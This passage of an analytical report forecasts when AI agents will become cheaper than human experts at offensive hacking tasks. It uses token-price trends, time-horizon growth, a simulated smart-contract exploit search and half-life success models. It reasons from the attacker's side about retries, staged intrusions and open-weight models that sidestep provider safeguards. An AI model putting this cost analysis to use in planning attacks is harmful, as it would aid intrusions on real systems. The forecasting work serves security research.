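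The cost of an attempt is the token price multiplied by the number of tokens, so it can fall even when the token price rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. Since it used less than an eighth as many tokens, the price per token must have nearly tripled.

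The frontier cost rises when a slightly better score takes far more computing. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of running the record-setting model on three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In its illustrative example, computing becomes 10 times cheaper but a 1% improvement takes 100 times as much of it, so the total cost rises tenfold.

The fixed-task cost is the right quantity for forecasting the crossover on a stated task. A forecaster who used the frontier cost would conclude that AI was getting more expensive, although it does bear on whether AI's cost relative to people's rises with task length. Token prices miss most of the improvement. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, estimates that they halve every 13 months for the cheapest class of models and every 19 months for the middle class, which means they fall by factors of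 1.9 and 1.6 a year. The fixed-task cost can fall much faster because a buyer can also switch to a smaller model once it is good enough for the task.

### Four estimates of the rate

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, took scores that earlier models had reached on six benchmarks. For each score, the researchers listed every new model that matched it at a lower token price than any previous model, then fitted an exponential curve to the prices. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score, with a median of 50. For example, the price of matching the original GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024.

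The highest rates were measured over short periods. The trend for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions rests on four models released within eight months, and the fastest trends all start after January 2024. Epoch AI doubted that they would last. A large decline over a few months may well be a one-time drop, and extending it for two years will give absurd results.

Epoch AI also left out reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering, because they use so many tokens that comparing token prices is misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, is a reasoning model. In February 2026, Epoch AI called its earlier study less than ideal evidence and estimated the decline at "very roughly" a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

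Gundlach and colleagues reached the same range by a better method. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, so cheap tokens don't make a model count as cheaper if it needs many more of them. They then estimated how the cost changed between April 2024 and November 2025 for models with equal scores. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, which suits a forecast about attackers who choose the best value.

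The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science questions (90% range 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for repairing software is 4.7, but it is based on only 13 data points and its range is 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen. This uncertainty matters for a forecast about hacking because an agent that repairs software uses tools over many steps, much as a hacking agent does.

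How fast the cost falls also depends on the score. On the science questions, the cost of achieving scores in the highest range fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest range. A task may therefore get cheaper fastest soon after models can first do it, and more slowly once small models can do it too.

To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any provider can host, so competition keeps profit margins low. With these models, the cost of matching a given level of performance on the science and mathematics questions fell by a factor of 4.6 to 4.7 a year. Hardware for the same amount of computing became about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. They attribute the remaining factor of about 3 to algorithmic progress, a broad term that includes better training data and training small models to imitate large ones.

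The cost-of-pass study by Erol and colleagues uses the measure closest to the one used here. According to Gundlach and colleagues, its results imply that cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and by a factor of 3.23 a year on the harder AIME competition.

These two rates are uncertain because the data cover only May 2024 to February 2025. With GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and an expert for the problems it could not solve, an AIME answer cost $14.01 on average. With o3-mini, from early 2025, it cost $2.03, a sevenfold fall in about nine months that is hard to reconcile with a rate of 3.23 a year. On MATH 500, the best single model lowered the cost from $0.96 to $0.21, which is less than fivefold. The endpoints suggest that the cost fell faster on AIME, even though AIME has the lower estimated rate. With so few models, the rate depends heavily on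 the curve the researchers fit.

| Study | What it measures | Annual fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du | Token price within a class of models | 1.6 to 1.9 times | 13 to 19 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Token price at a fixed score | 9 to 900 times, median 50 | 1.2 to 3.8 months, median 2.1 |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost per correct answer, with an expert as fallback | 3.2 and 24.5 times | 7.1 and 2.6 months |
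| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 4.7 to 11.7 times | 3.4 to 5.4 months |

Except for Du's, all these estimates rely on benchmark scores, which can exaggerate the fall in cost. Developers may train a model on a benchmark's own questions by accident, or on similar ones deliberately. Suppose a large model costs $10 per attempt and solves half the problems, both on a public benchmark and on new tasks. A small model costs $1 per attempt and also solves half the benchmark, but only 10% of the new tasks. The cost per success has then fallen tenfold on the benchmark, from $20 to $2, but has only halved on new tasks, from $20 to $10.

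Epoch AI suspects that part of the measured fall in cost comes from small models trained to imitate larger ones, which do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. A hacker's target is nearly always unfamiliar to the model, so the cost of hacking could be falling much more slowly than the published rates. Private tasks that testers keep unchanged for several years would give a better estimate.

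### Evidence from offensive tasks

Only one published series tracks the cost of an offensive task over several generations of models. It concerns smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. A flaw in the code can let an attacker take the money directly. In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes that Anthropic supports, collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave an agent each contract's code and up to an hour in a simulated copy of the blockchain. The agent succeeded if it increased its cryptocurrency balance by at least a set amount.

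The study measured the trend on contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the answers. Over four generations of Claude models, released within about six months, the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2%. The chart's caption gives 65.8%, and the study also reports an average fall of 22% per generation, which would compound to only about 53% over three steps. These figures imply that tokens per exploit fall by a factor of between 4 and 11 per year, close to the factor of 5 to 10 in the general studies.

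This series counts tokens, so unlike a cost per success, it doesn't reflect changes in token prices. It also appears to leave out failed runs, although the biggest improvement was that agents failed less often. Within a year, the share of these contracts that agents could exploit rose from 2% to 56%. The cost per success therefore probably fell faster than the number of tokens.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether such attacks would be profitable. In October 2025, they ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. GPT-5 found two exploitable flaws worth $3,694 in total. The runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 each. Per flaw, the average cost was $1,738 and the average revenue was $1,847, leaving a profit of $109.

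The search would have lost money if it had found one fewer flaw. With only two successes, the true cost per flaw could be anywhere from about $480 to $14,000, so the experiment can't establish whether this kind of attack was profitable. AI does look cheaper than people at the search itself, since $1.22 buys 44 seconds of an expert's time at $100 an hour. But an expert would not read every contract, and Xiao and colleagues expect that attackers using AI could also skip many of the unpromising ones.

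Only two of the 2,849 runs succeeded, so nearly all the money went on contracts where GPT-5 found nothing. Cutting the tokens of successful runs by 70% would hardly have changed the total cost. To project the cost of a search like this, a forecaster needs the trends in the cost of an average run and in the share of flaws that agents find.

If the cost per flaw fell fivefold in a year, it would drop to about $350. Profit might not grow by the same amount, because cheap searches attract competitors. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker exploited it independently and took about $1,000.

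Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, provides a second and much shorter series, with only two models, too few to establish a trend. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about eleven weeks later. OpenAI had lowered its token prices in the meantime. If AISI paid list prices, the newer model's run would have cost roughly $210 to $250 at the older model's rates, so price cuts explain less than a third of the saving, and the rest must come from the newer model using fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them.

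The step before that, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, was larger. Sol never solved the range, so AISI could not calculate a cost per success until Astra came out. METR (2026) points to evidence that new models mainly extend the set of tasks AI can do reliably, and improve less in efficiency. A fixed-task trend can start only once some model succeeds, so it can't be used to forecast dates for tasks that no model can do yet.

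### Price changes in 2026

The table shows the main changes in OpenAI's list prices between July and November 2026, in dollars per million tokens. *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), a post on the company's developer forum, gives the old and new prices of the GPT-5.6 models.

| Date | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, small | $1.00, cut to $0.20 | $6.00, cut to $1.20 |
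| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra, medium | $2.50, cut to $2.00 | $15.00, cut to $12.00 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, large | $5.00, cut to $4.00 | $30.00, cut to $20.00 |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra, new top model | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 |

OpenAI attributes the July cuts to greater efficiency. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level software that runs the models, which cut the cost of serving them by 20%. Competition probably played a part too. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cuts came only three weeks after the models' launch and cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

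When GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's best model in September, the price per token rose to two and a half times what it had been. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, in which GPT-6 Astra cost about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks at maximum effort and scored two points higher. A forecaster who looked only at token prices would have wrongly concluded that AI coding had become much more expensive.

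About four weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* announced a model with nearly the same performance as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the token price. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT-6.1 Sol delivers near-flagship intelligence at a quarter of the cost* (2026), Artificial Analysis scored it one point lower than Astra, at less than a quarter of the cost per task. A single release is a poor basis for extrapolation, since a fourfold fall every four weeks would compound to a fall of tens of millions of times a year. OpenAI estimates that Luna matches the best models of mid-2025 at about 6% of the cost per task, a fall of roughly 17 times in a year. That is faster than the 5 to 10 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues found, but OpenAI's estimate comes from advertising for its own product.

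TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists the November prices, which match those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Agents benefit most from the largest cut, which lowered the price of re-reading stored text from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. Buyers who can wait for their results pay half price. That discount could suit a search through thousands of contracts, but it is little use to an agent that needs each reply before it can choose its next command.

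Attackers may not benefit from these cuts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that stricter safeguards came with the lower prices, and that OpenAI expects the safeguards to hinder even some legitimate security work. A forecast about ordinary criminals should therefore give more weight to the open-weight trend, in which costs fall by a factor of 4.6 to 4.7 a year.

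### What could slow the fall

Some current prices are temporary. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the August cut as promotional and guarantees it only until 21 November. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the introductory price of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash will double on 1 January 2027. An announced increase may not happen, however. Anthropic planned to raise the input price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3 in September but cancelled the increase three weeks beforehand.

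Outsiders can't tell how far providers sell below cost, so a forecaster should test what would happen if subsidies ended. If every price doubled once and the trend then continued, each future crossover would come later by the time it takes costs to halve, which is about five months if costs fall fivefold a year.

Providers can cut prices by taking less profit only until no profit is left. On competition mathematics, the cost fell by a factor of 11.7 a year across all models but only 4.7 for open-weight ones, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute such differences largely to competition. If profits could shrink no further, the cost would halve every 5.4 months instead of every 3.4.

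A shortage of chips would also slow the fall in cost. Models need large amounts of fast memory to run, so scarce memory chips make every token more expensive to produce. However, better hardware explains only a factor of about 1.4 in the annual fall. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, algorithmic progress alone would still halve the cost about every seven months. If hardware became 30% more expensive each year, the cost would halve about every nine months.

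Newer models may need more tokens per task, which would cancel part of any price cut. For a fixed task, the attacker can avoid this by staying with an older model, as long as someone still offers it. Gundlach and colleagues found that some old models became more expensive when cheap providers stopped hosting them, and they left those increases out of their trend. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware doesn't depend on providers to keep hosting it.

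Replacing models with ever smaller ones may also reach a limit. Epoch AI suggests that below some size, no amount of training can make a model a capable general agent. Short hacking exercises would probably reach that limit first, but agents already do most of them for less than an expert would charge, so a slower fall in cost there would not change which is cheaper.

For an offensive task that some model can already do, a reasonable central assumption is that the cost per success halves every five months. A cautious range for the halving time is three and a half months, if costs fall tenfold a year, to about nine, if hardware becomes more expensive. If an agent now costs four times as much per success as an expert, two halvings would make the two costs equal. That would take ten months at the central rate, seven at the fastest and a year and a half at the slowest, provided the expert's cost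 stays the same.

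## Projecting success on longer tasks and what they cost

Falling prices matter most for tasks that some model can already do. For a task too long for today's models, the success rate is close to zero, and the forecaster has to estimate how fast it will rise. Researchers usually do this with the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

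### How researchers fit a time horizon

METR, which developed the method for software tasks, pays professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths, in human time, at which the curve predicts 50% and 80% success.

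On this curve, the odds of success fall by the same proportion every time the task doubles in length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, so each doubling cuts the odds by about 45%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed at about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

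A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The second step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date and fit an exponential curve, usually through only the models that were the best when released. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months, it will be H₀ × 2^(t/D) after t months. A three-hour horizon that doubles every six months would reach 12 hours in a year. METR found that an exponential fits its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. Growth could still level off, but METR has seen no sign of it.

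### How fast horizons for hacking have grown

Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, cites a June 2025 estimate that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, which was doubling roughly every five months. According to Clark, a larger 2026 study by Lyptus Research found that the horizon doubled every 9.8 months for the best models since 2019, and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The two newest models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

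Comparing the two studies directly would suggest the horizon grew about thirtyfold, or five doublings, in less than a year. Much of that growth probably comes from changes in measurement. Lyptus used different tasks and better data on human completion times, and Peters allowed each model only one attempt. A forecaster should fit a trend only to horizons measured on the same tasks in the same way.

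AISI has its own series, measured on its private hacking tasks.

| Estimate | Models covered | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Up to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Up to late 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
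| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Within three months, AISI shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. Over two years, the horizon would grow eightfold at the old rate and 34-fold at the new one. When AISI left out one model at a time, the new estimate ranged only from 4.1 to 5.0 months. That range understates the uncertainty, since the previous estimate is far outside it.

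The next two models AISI tested, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Horizons for software tasks have grown at a similar pace. AISI calculates from METR's results that the horizon at 80% success has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because training by trial and error will by then take up a sizeable share of developers' computing and can't expand as quickly.

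### What the token cap hides

For its estimates, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which is very low by its own standards. Without this cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

Even with the cap, the tasks have become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones in every run. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every run, and also solved the sixth after AISI removed the cap. When a model never fails at the longest tasks, we can tell that its horizon is longer than those tasks but not how much longer. METR has more long tasks. It raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 in January 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's measurements are still unreliable above 16 hours.

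The token cap also affects the horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the cap from 2 million to 10 million tokens. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, an increase that large would otherwise take ten months.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later analysis, finds that newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend is therefore about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the low limit, it would be about 2.9 months at the high one.

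That would mean growth of about 17-fold a year, which is too fast to extrapolate from one year of models. The 14-hour horizon is also longer than AISI's longest task (12 hours), so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Still, a forecast based on the 4.7-month trend applies to attackers who limit themselves to 2.5 million tokens, which few attackers with a valuable target would do.

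McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked more closely at what changes from one generation of models to the next. Their hacking data cover ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. For all ten models, the success rate was still rising at that limit.

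They divided the improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five runs. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Across hacking and five other fields, newer models consistently had greater reach and were nearly always more reliable, but efficiency improved less consistently. Hacking had one of the largest gains in efficiency, and its gains in reach and reliability were greatest on the harder tasks.

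Models' growing ability to complete longer tasks matters most to a forecaster, because it can't be predicted from the falling cost of a fixed task. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, so a forecast for a particular task can fail even if the overall trend holds.

### The half-life model

To turn a horizon into a cost, a forecaster needs to know how the success rate changes with task length. In 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of the task, measured in human working time. The success rate then halves each time the task length increases by the agent's 50% horizon. If H is that horizon and h is the task length, the success rate is p = 2^(−h/H). An agent with a 10-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of 10-hour tasks, 25% of 20-hour tasks and 12.5%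 of 30-hour tasks.

Now suppose that an attempt costs k for each human-hour of the task, and that a person costs w an hour and always succeeds. One attempt costs kh, so the agent's cost per success is kh × 2^(h/H). The person's is wh. The length h appears in both and cancels out, which leaves AI cheaper as long as 2^(h/H) is less than w/k. Taking logarithms gives the limit:

h < H × log₂(w/k)

If an attempt costs 3% of what a person costs, w/k is about 33 and its base-2 logarithm is about 5, so AI is cheaper on tasks up to about five times its 50% horizon. At that length, the agent succeeds about 3% of the time, so it needs about 33 attempts on average, which together cost about as much as the person.

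The table shows how the limit responds to lower prices and to a longer horizon.

| Change | 50% horizon | Cost of an attempt, relative to a person | Longest task on which AI is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 3% | 51 hours |
| Prices halve | 10 hours | 1.5% | 61 hours |
| Prices fall tenfold | 10 hours | 0.3% | 84 hours |
| Horizon doubles | 20 hours | 3% | 101 hours |

Halving the price adds only one horizon to the limit, while doubling the horizon doubles the limit. Even a tenfold fall in prices raises the limit less than one doubling of the horizon does, because the number of attempts needed per success grows exponentially with task length. A task of ten horizons needs about a thousand attempts per success, and no plausible price cut makes up for that. On this model, a forecaster who cares about long operations should follow horizons much more closely than prices.

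Human experts also fail, which makes the AI comparatively cheaper per success. If the expert succeeds only half the time, each human success costs twice as much, and the limit rises by one horizon.

The cost of an attempt relative to an expert's also varies a lot between models. On The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour range, an attempt with Opus cost about $85, or $4.25 per human-hour. That is about 4% of an expert's $100 an hour, which puts the limit at 4.6 horizons. An attempt with Mythos Preview cost an estimated $425, or 21% of the expert's cost, which lowers the limit to 2.2 horizons. But Mythos Preview's horizon was much longer, so it could still be cheaper on a long task.

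The formula assumes that k stays the same as tasks get longer. AISI tested something close to this by comparing the human time for 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each one. It reports a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. An exponent of 1.0 would mean k is constant, but at 0.7 a task ten times as long needs only five times as many tokens, so k halves.

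AISI's rough examples don't fit that exponent. AISI gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Between an hour and a 40-hour week, tokens would rise about a thousandfold and human time only fortyfold, so k would grow steeply. The Last Ones fits the exponent better, since no model completed its 20 hours of human work with a budget below 30 million tokens. Because the evidence is mixed, a forecaster should measure k on the longest tasks available rather than assume that a figure from one-hour exercises applies to a week of work.

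### If the risk of failure isn't constant

An agent that notices its mistakes can recover from them, and one that has understood the target in the first few hours may be less likely to fail in the next few. The risk of failure would then fall as the task goes on. Ord now thinks this is probably the case. One curve with this property is p = 2^(−(h/H)^0.6), in which the success rate drops quickly at first and then more slowly as tasks get longer.

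METR's logistic curve falls even more slowly on long tasks. The table compares the three curves, assuming that the logistic curve has the average slope of 0.6 and that each attempt costs 3% as much as a person.

| | Constant risk | Falling risk | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Success at 5 times the horizon | 3% | 16% | 20% |
| Success at 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
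| AI is cheaper up to | 5 horizons | 15 horizons | 55 horizons |
| The same, after prices halve | 6 horizons | 20 horizons | 126 horizons |

The choice of curve changes the limit elevenfold. It also affects whether prices matter, because on the logistic curve halving the price more than doubles the limit. The last two curves are almost identical at twice the horizon and differ noticeably only on much longer tasks. Successes on those tasks are rare and researchers have few of them to test, so there is very little data to show which curve is right.

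The limit of 55 horizons is probably far too high, because the logistic curve pools many different tasks, while an attacker retries the same one. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps with the mixed third. Six failures in a row on a task are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%, so more attempts might succeed on some of the tasks that always failed, but would probably still fail on many.

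The same thing could explain the logistic curve's 20% success rate on tasks five times as long as the agent's time horizon. If the agent always solves one in five of these tasks and never solves the rest, retrying doesn't help, and a 20% success rate is useful only to an attacker with many possible targets.

A horizon measured on one kind of task may not apply to another, either. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the risk of failure per hour is constant, that implies a horizon of about 11.5 hours and a success rate of 49% to 62% on tasks of 8 to 12 hours. But on AISI's other tasks of that length, GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time, with far fewer tokens. Ten attempts are a small sample, but the gap suggests that a long chain of linked steps is harder than a self-contained puzzle that takes a person about as long.

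McFadyen and colleagues tested retries, though not on hacking, by comparing one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. They counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks and probably the closest of their tests to hacking, the ten short runs raised the average success rate only from 66% to 72%. On medical questions they raised it from 50% to 78%. The benefit was smaller for newer models, and with Opus 4.6 the ten short runs did worse than the single long one on TerminalBench. As models improve, a larger share of the budget should probably go to fewer, longer runs.

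Attackers can avoid much of the exponential cost if they can save their progress. A task five horizons long with a constant risk of failure takes 32 attempts on average if the attacker starts over after each failure. Each attempt covers five horizons of work, for a total of 160 horizons. If the attacker can divide the task into five one-horizon stages and repeat only the stage that failed, each stage takes two attempts on average, for a total of 10 horizons. The cost falls sixteenfold with no change in the model or its price.

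Hacking often has natural stages, such as gaining control of one machine before moving to the next. To continue from a completed stage, the agent has to know that the stage succeeded and keep the access it gained. If defenders notice the intrusion and remove the agent, it has to start over, and the failure cost rises. Suppose an agent has a 10-hour horizon and each attempt costs 3% of what an expert would charge at $100 an hour. A 40-hour task then costs $1,920 per success before failure costs, compared with $4,000 for the expert. Each success comes with an average of 15 failures, so a cost of about $139 per failure would cancel the AI's advantage.

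### The dispute over frontier cost

All these limits depend on the ratio of an attempt's cost to a person's cost. If that ratio rises with each new generation of models, they will be able to do long tasks well before they can do them more cheaply than a person.

Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that this may be happening. He defines a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human hours. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon that spends $20 on a two-hour task has an hourly cost of $10.

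Ord estimated the models' hourly cost from a METR chart that shows the horizon each model reaches for a given amount of spending. The human line rises steadily, at $120 an hour or more. The models' lines rise steeply and then flatten, so each model has a spending level at which its hourly cost is lowest. That lowest cost ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. The models were much more expensive near their longest horizons. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

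Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He was cautious about the cost figures themselves because METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of o1, an older and expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower. The chart also covered few models, and Ord did not plot their costs against release dates.

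METR also publishes data on individual runs, and pricing each run gives a very different result. On tasks close to a model's 50% horizon, the median successful run costs about 3% of what a person would cost, with no upward trend across model generations. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, whereas on METR's chart GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range.

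The gap arises because a budget is the most a run may cost, and most runs cost less. Suppose a model costs $5 per human-hour of work on every task and has a 50% horizon of 1.6 hours. That horizon depends partly on the model's successes at four-hour tasks, which cost $20 each, so the budget must be at least $20 to reach the full horizon. Dividing $20 by 1.6 hours gives $12.50 an hour, two and a half times the true cost. In METR's data, this method overstates the median cost of a successful run by a factor of 9 to 64.

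The same effect would make hacking look increasingly expensive. When Lyptus allowed GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens, the model's horizon became 3.4 times as long, so the token limit per hour of horizon rose by almost half. But an agent that finishes a short task early doesn't use the rest of its allowance.

Counting only the cost of successful runs has the opposite bias. Among tasks of the same length, a model probably succeeds at the ones that are cheap for it, and the attacker also has to pay for failed runs. In METR's data, including failed runs noticeably raises the median cost for OpenAI's early reasoning models (o1-preview, o1 and o3) but hardly changes it for most other models.

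In hacking, the difference could be larger. In Irregular's network challenge, an average failed run cost nearly six times as much as a successful one. If a successful run costs 3% of the human cost and a failed run costs 17.5%, the cost per success at the 50% horizon is about 20% of the human cost. But the half-life limit falls from five horizons to 2.7, because nearly all the spending on long tasks goes to failed runs. Forecasters should therefore check that 3% is the cost of an average attempt before putting it into the formula.

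A stricter calculation avoids most of this bias by remeasuring the horizon, counting a run as a success only if it also cost less than a set fraction of the human cost. With caps between a quarter and one thirty-second of the human cost, the 50% horizon still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. If a buyer stops every run at one thirty-second of the human cost and half of them succeed, a success costs at most one sixteenth of what a person would charge, including the cost of failed runs. The trends at the tightest caps are based on fewer models. The prices are also approximate, because METR's data give each run's total tokens without separating input from output.

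Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, distinguishes two reasons the newest models cost more to run. They take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, and they may cost more relative to a human doing the same task. Only the second makes AI less competitive. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with some exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the argument with invented data, so they don't test it.

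Ord replied that the distinction was promising but that Greenblatt might have drawn it in the wrong place. He pointed out that even when a new model beats an old one at every budget, the new model's lowest hourly cost can still be higher. Greenblatt then objected that METR had produced the chart's curves by cutting off runs meant to use a large budget, so the curves don't show the best a model could do with a small one. GPT-5, for example, often didn't give its answer until its budget had nearly run out. Ord accepted this point.

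METR (2026) also distinguishes measuring progress within one long run from starting separate runs with different budgets. It suggests telling both agents and people their budget in advance, because they would plan a day's work differently from a week's.

On this evidence, the newest models probably cost much less than people on tasks at the models' 50% horizons, and Ord's figures of $120 and $350 an hour are too high. A slow rise in the models' cost relative to people is less certain, because both calculations use software tasks and neither measures cost per success directly.

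On the central assumption, the cost of a fixed task halves about every five months, so even Ord's highest figure, $350 an hour, would fall to $120 in about eight months. If half the attempts fail and each costs the full amount, the starting point is $700 per successful hour, and the wait is about 13 months. A forecaster who thinks Ord is right should therefore add roughly a year to the date when a model first reaches the necessary horizon.

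## Turning the trends into a date with uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster is estimating when AI will become cheaper than an expert at one task. The expert needs 20 hours at $60 an hour and always succeeds, so each success costs $1,200. On 1 December 2026, the best-value agent costs $40 per attempt and succeeds in 0.5% of attempts, so each success costs $8,000, and the ratio of AI cost to human cost is 6.7. In this invented example, two reasonable methods of estimating when AI will become cheaper give dates almost a year apart.

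### Two methods, two dates

The cost-trend method uses the rate at which the cost of a fixed task falls. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the time to the crossover in years is

t = ln(6.7) / ln(r)

At a fivefold fall per year, that is about 1.2 years, or early February 2028. At tenfold, it is 0.8 years, or late September 2027.

The horizon method keeps the cost of an attempt at $40 and estimates when the agent will succeed often enough to match the expert's cost of $1,200 per success. That requires a 3.3% success rate, since $40 divided by 3.3% is about $1,200. On the half-life curve, a 0.5% success rate on a 20-hour task implies a 50% horizon of 2.6 hours, and a 3.3% success rate implies 4.1 hours, so the horizon has to grow by slightly more than half. If it doubles every 5.7 months, that takes 3.6 months and the crossover would come in March 2027. If it doubles every 9.8 months,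 that takes 6.3 months and the crossover would come in June 2027.

The methods disagree because the half-life curve is very steep for tasks much longer than the horizon. This task is 7.6 times as long as the horizon, so lengthening the horizon by 1% raises the success rate by about 5%. For a task as long as the horizon, the gain is only 0.7%. Estimates of the cost trend come mostly from benchmarks on which models already score fairly well, so they may not apply to a task that an agent almost always fails. If the horizon doubles every 5.7 months, the horizon method also predicts that cost will fall fivefold a year once the agent succeeds about a third of the time.

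The horizon method's date depends heavily on the success curve, too. The table uses the same three curves as before.

| Success curve | Implied 50% horizon today | Months to crossover, 5.7-month doubling | Months to crossover, 9.8-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (half-life) | 2.6 hours | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Falling risk | 40 minutes | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| Logistic | Under 3 minutes | 18 | 31 |

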